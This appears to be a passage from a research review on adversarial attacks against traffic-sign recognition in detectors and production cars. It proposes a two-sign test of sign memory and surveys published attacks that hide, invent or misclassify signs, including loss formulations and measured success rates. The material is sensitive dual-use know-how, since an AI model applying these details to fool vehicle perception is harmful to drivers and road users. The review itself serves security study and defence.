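The test would need both orders, because a car that showed 45 after the first sequence could be showing either the last limit it read or the higher one.

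The experimenter would have to switch the signs quickly, for instance by putting them on the two sides of a hinged panel, because the tracker might lose the first sign during a long gap and treat the second as a new object. The signs would also have to appear in the same place, because a car that stored them a meter apart might show them one after the other as it passed. A video of the car's display would reveal this. The experimenter would also need to clear the car's memory between runs, as Ma and colleagues did in their tests.

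Tests that show both signs for equal times cannot reveal whether the car keeps the last sign it read or takes a vote over the most recent frames. Further runs could show one sign for three seconds and the other for one, in both orders. If the car kept the sign shown longer in both orders, it would be using a vote. Gradually shortening the displays would also measure the memorization time, which is unknown.

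Both signs appear the same size from a parked car, so the test would have to use a moving car to reveal a rule that gives more weight to larger images. At 5 mph, there would be enough time to turn the panel when the car is 15 meters away.

For stop signs, the experimenter could watch the display while the car was still parked. In a car that displays both stop signs and speed limits, such as Wang and colleagues' Car 2, replacing a stop sign with a 45 sign would show whether the stop sign icon disappears at once, stays on until the car passes, or shares the display with the new limit.

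Three runs in each order would take about 20 minutes, since Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car for three runs with each of 14 signs, or roughly three minutes a run. If a car kept one of the two readings at random, the chance of all six runs matching the keep-first pattern would be 1 in 64.

A test with two clear signs is not quite the same as one with a single altered sign, whose readings may be less confident and may alternate many times. A software update could also change the result. But researchers could use the result to choose which distances to measure. For a car that keeps its first reading, they would measure the range at which the camera first reads a sign. In that range, Jia and colleagues' targeted attack on the low sign worked in 3% of the frames they counted.

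## Why security research has concentrated on hidden and invented signs

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on their four production cars. They describe misclassification as "less studied in the security community" and suggest that this may be because its consequences are "relatively indirect" compared with hiding or inventing a sign. Their description covers only security research, and they did not test their explanation.

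Wang and colleagues also tabulate six works from 2017 to 2024 that hid or invented signs in physical tests with patches or posters. Five of the six hid signs, four invented them, and two included a test on a car. The table was compiled to list only such attacks, so it cannot show how rare other attacks are. It includes Jia and colleagues' paper for its hiding and appearing attacks but has no column for the paper's two misclassification attacks. It also omits the Harman and McAfee tests, in which production cars read a specific wrong speed limit.

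### Counting by venue and type of attack

Security researchers publish mostly at security venues such as NDSS, CCS and WOOT, while computer vision researchers have their own, such as CVPR and ICCV. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on autonomous vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025 in security, vision, robotics and mobile computing. Its table of attack methods gives the attack's goal for 45 of these studies. In 32 the attack hides something, and in seven it changes an object's class.

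These totals are a poor guide to research on traffic signs because most of the studies concern LiDAR, radar or combinations of sensors, where attacks usually aim to hide an obstacle or invent one. The table lists only four studies under traffic sign recognition, and three of those include a change of class. The paper by Jia and colleagues and an infrared laser attack by Sato and colleagues are two of the three. Khan and colleagues also code studies inconsistently, marking the production-car study by Wang and colleagues as a hiding attack in one table and as "object misclassification" in another.

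Unlike Wang and colleagues, Gupta and Passerone devote the passage on traffic signs in their recent survey, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), almost entirely to misclassification. Their examples include shadows (Zhong and colleagues), stripes of LED light that only the camera records, and patches that reflect a car's headlights at night. They also describe how Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a model then classified as 80. This is probably the example that Laskov's newsletter attributes to a flashlight. Gupta and Passerone present the mirror experiment as a study of sign classification and mention no production car.

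Sorting some of the best-known physical attacks on signs by venue gives partial support to the claim:

| Work | Venue | Hides | Invents | Changes class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers against a classifier | CVPR 2018 (vision) | | | Yes |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | WOOT 2018 (security) | Yes | Yes | |
| Zhao and colleagues | CCS 2019 (security) | Yes | Yes | |
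| *Phantom of the ADAS* | CCS 2020 (security) | | Yes | |
| Jia and colleagues | NDSS 2022 (security) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues, shadows | CVPR 2022 (vision) | | | Yes |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, simulated drives | ICCV 2023 (vision) | Yes | | |
| Sato and colleagues, infrared laser | NDSS 2024 (security) | | | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, production cars | NDSS 2025 (security) | Yes | | |

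Of the six works at security venues, four include attacks that hide signs, four include attacks that invent them, and two include attacks that change a sign's class, with some works covering more than one type. The sample is small and leaves out many papers, so it supports only the claim that misclassification attacks are less studied than the other two types.

The type of model explains the pattern better than the venue does. Researchers are still actively studying misclassification in 2025 and 2026, but mostly on classifiers that receive cropped pictures of signs. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) belongs to a line of work on attacks that imitate natural disturbances, including fallen leaves, shadows and raindrops. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports attacks on only one network, LISA-CNN, chosen because it is the most common model for the task.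 The targeted attacks by Zimmer and colleagues, the edge patches by Ji and colleagues and the infrared display in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* are also aimed at classifiers.

A classifier cannot miss a sign, so changing the class is the only way to attack it. A detector can also miss a sign or report one that isn't there, and once researchers turned to detectors, they mostly studied those failures. Work on misclassification in detectors and in cars is scarce.

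### The dispute over detectors in 2017 and 2018

The turn to detectors began with an argument about whether altered stop signs threatened cars at all. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such signs probably did not. The University of Illinois group photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures to try to fool the detector YOLO. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, equivalent to a few meters from a full-size sign.

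At 0.5 meters, one of the researchers' three methods cut the share of signs that YOLO detected from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 meters, YOLO detected 28% of clean prints and 27% of altered ones, so the pattern had lost its effect. The researchers concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a narrow range of distances. Their evidence was thin, because YOLO also missed most of the clean prints at 1.5 meters. They had also computed each pattern from a single picture, without averaging over distances.

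Even in this first test, attacking a detector meant hiding the sign. To attack a classifier, Lu and colleagues could specify the wrong answer they wanted as a list with a one for the target class and zeros elsewhere. They found no equivalent for YOLO, whose output covers many boxes at once, so they aimed for an output close to zero everywhere, "meaning that nothing is detected".

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), an early version of the sticker paper by Eykholt and colleagues, appeared the same month. It reports a test in which the researchers covered a stop sign with a subtly altered poster and filmed it from a moving car. They cropped the sign out of every tenth video frame and ran a classifier on the cropped images, and it labelled all of them as a 45 mph limit.

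The Illinois group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the other team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign shown in the paper's pictures, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. Lu and colleagues published no counts, saying the effects were too strong to need a significance test.

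Lu and colleagues argued that a cropped picture is a poor substitute for a detector's input. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. The classifiers received pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker has more pixels to overcome. A detector also rarely places its box exactly around the sign, so the pattern has to work wherever it falls within the box. They concluded that an attack on a sign classifier was "of no particular interest", since no application needs a sign classifier by itself.

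This was a fair criticism of the method, but the October test could not show that detectors resist misclassification. The other team had computed the patterns for a different model, and they failed to transfer to these detectors. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune. Both detectors had also learned their classes from COCO, so they could not have reported a 45 mph limit however well the stickers worked.

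Lu and colleagues described the danger as misclassification, asking readers to imagine a stencil and a can of spray paint that would make a detector read a stop sign as a yield sign. None of the later experiments in this dispute tested anything like it.

Two months later the Illinois group reversed its position. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to compute patterns and kept the rest for validation and testing. Their loss is the average, over N training frames, of the highest stop sign score in any box:

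Φ(T) = (1/N) × the sum over i of max φ(b), for all stop sign boxes b in frame i

Here T is the pattern and φ(b) is the score for "stop sign" in box b. Lowering Φ makes the detector miss the stop sign, and it does not matter whether the detector then reports nothing or a different object. In some pictures it reported a vase or a kite.

The group pasted three patterns into the video frames digitally, then printed them and drove past. These are the frames in which Faster R-CNN still detected a stop sign:

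| Pattern | Pasted into video | Printed | Real sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, the most extreme | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern made a large difference once printed. The real signs were 20 inches across and the altered ones 30, which made the altered signs easier to detect and may explain why the first pattern seems to have helped the detector. The third pattern worked better in front of trees, where the detector found that sign in 17% of frames and the real one in 92%. Against the sky, it found them in 49% and 63%. Small stickers succeeded only occasionally.

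Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues answered in the same month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which showed a stop sign with two stickers that YOLO either mislabelled or failed to detect until the camera was close. The note gave no success rates, but the full paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), reported them for YOLO v2 and tested whether the attacks transferred to Faster R-CNN. In the transfer test, an adversarial poster kept Faster R-CNN from detecting the stop sign in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, while the stickers did so in 58.9% and 18.9%.

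The team again used a loss that lowered the highest stop sign probability in any box. They explained that an attacker has to control both the box confidence and the class probabilities in every box, and YOLO v2 produces 1,805 boxes. Their other attack used stickers on a wall or cupboard to make the detector detect a nonexistent stop sign, which worked in 25% to 79% of frames. They left to future work an attack that would "preserve the bounding box of an object, but alter its label", and said that its success would have major safety implications.

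Chen and colleagues had already tried this in *ShapeShifter*. They computed their pattern against all the regions that Faster R-CNN proposed around the sign, and chose "person" and "sports ball" as targets because those objects resemble a stop sign in size and shape. Indoors, the sports ball pattern produced its target class in 40% of photographs, less than half the rate for the person pattern. The rates for fainter versions were 27% and 13%. In the drive-by tests, the patterns mostly hid the sign instead of changing its class.

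The patterns also transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested the 15 indoor photographs of each pattern on seven other detectors. With the untargeted pattern, six detectors still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found one in 12. The targeted person pattern did better. Three detectors found a stop sign in at most four photographs, but the other four found one in at least 11. Jia and colleagues later found the opposite, with untargeted patterns transferring far better than targeted ones. Which kind transfers better may depend on the particular patterns as much as on whether they are targeted.

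By the middle of 2018, researchers had a simple loss for hiding a stop sign from a detector, but the main attempt to change the class the detector assigned to the sign had been hard to control. Wang and colleagues' table of hiding and appearing attacks begins with the Illinois group's December paper. Given this sequence, the dispute is a likely origin of the interest in hiding, although none of the researchers describe it that way.

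### Reasons that researchers have given

Wang and colleagues chose to test hiding attacks because hiding "can most directly impair the function" of a commercial system, by making the system useless for the hidden sign. But misreading a sign also takes away the correct reading and puts a false one in its place, so hiding is not a more complete failure, although it is simpler to describe.

An older objection further weakens the case for hiding attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that computing stickers for a stop sign takes far more effort and expertise than putting a bag over it or knocking it down. Storms also blow signs over, and some intersections lack stop signs they should have. A self-driving car must therefore cope with missing stop signs even if nobody attacks it.

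The same paper notes that an attacker could cover a sign with a picture of another one, so the objection about effort also applies to misclassification. The objection about design applies less, because a fallback for missing signs can help only if the car first recognizes that the sign is false.

The suggestion that a wrong class has "relatively indirect" consequences is harder to defend. Both errors do harm only through what the driver or the car does next, whether that is speeding up or braking for a misread limit or failing to slow down for a hidden one. As the comparison of harms showed, which error is worse depends on the old limit, the false limit and how the car uses them. Researchers may still have chosen as they did because they believed the suggestion, even if it is wrong.

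Not all security researchers believed this. In one of the main security papers on signs, Jia and colleagues rank the effects in nearly the opposite order to Wang and colleagues. Of the four attacks they built, they call only the untargeted and targeted misclassification attacks "life-threatening in the real world". They also call the targeted attack "more destructive", but they are comparing it with the untargeted attack, not with hiding. They did not measure harm to support either description.

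The reason with the most evidence is that detectors are difficult to attack. Both sides of the 2017 dispute explained why results on classifiers might not apply to detectors, and Eykholt's team explicitly left changing a sign's label for later work. This is a weaker reason to neglect misclassification today, because Jia and colleagues answered the question left open in 2018 by making YOLO v5 report a chosen wrong speed limit in most frames from a moving car. Transferring a targeted attack to an unknown system is still difficult, but most hiding attacks also failed on the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

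### Reasons that are plausible but undocumented

Hiding is easier to score than misclassification when testing a model. The experimenter counts the frames in which the detector reports no stop sign and divides by the total, as Eykholt's team did. Scoring a change of class requires more decisions, such as how to count a frame in which the detector reports two objects. In one of Chen and colleagues' frames, it reported both an apple and a sports ball. But the simple count combines two outcomes, because the detector may have mislabeled the sign or detected nothing.

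On a production car, misclassification is easier to score than hiding, because a wrong number on the display is much clearer evidence that the attack worked than a blank display.

Researchers may also have focused on hiding because of the detectors available to them. In 2018, the downloadable versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN were usually trained on COCO, whose only traffic sign class is the stop sign, so *ShapeShifter* used "person" and "sports ball" as the target classes for its altered stop signs. Jia and colleagues later trained their own detector on traffic signs, so relying on COCO was a matter of convenience.

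Cars report only a few kinds of sign, which also limits misclassification attacks in a way that attackers cannot change. Many misclassification attacks that work in the laboratory would therefore only hide the sign on the road. Changing one speed limit into another avoids this problem in any car that reads speed limits.

Researchers may also have assumed that a supervising driver would correct a wrong speed limit. If drivers notice a wrong limit more easily than a missing one, hiding a sign would be the worse attack. The assumption is less convincing for a car that adjusts its own speed, because the car may already be accelerating when the driver notices.

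Finally, hiding may have attracted attention because it looked effective. Papers reported that it worked in most frames, but until 2024 researchers had no measure of how a car with sign memory would handle the frames where it failed. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the success rates of three hiding attacks to account for memory, and the rates fell sharply. The effect of memory on misclassification attacks, by contrast, depends on the car's override rule. Researchers now have less reason to expect that hiding is easier than misclassification to transfer from a model to a car.
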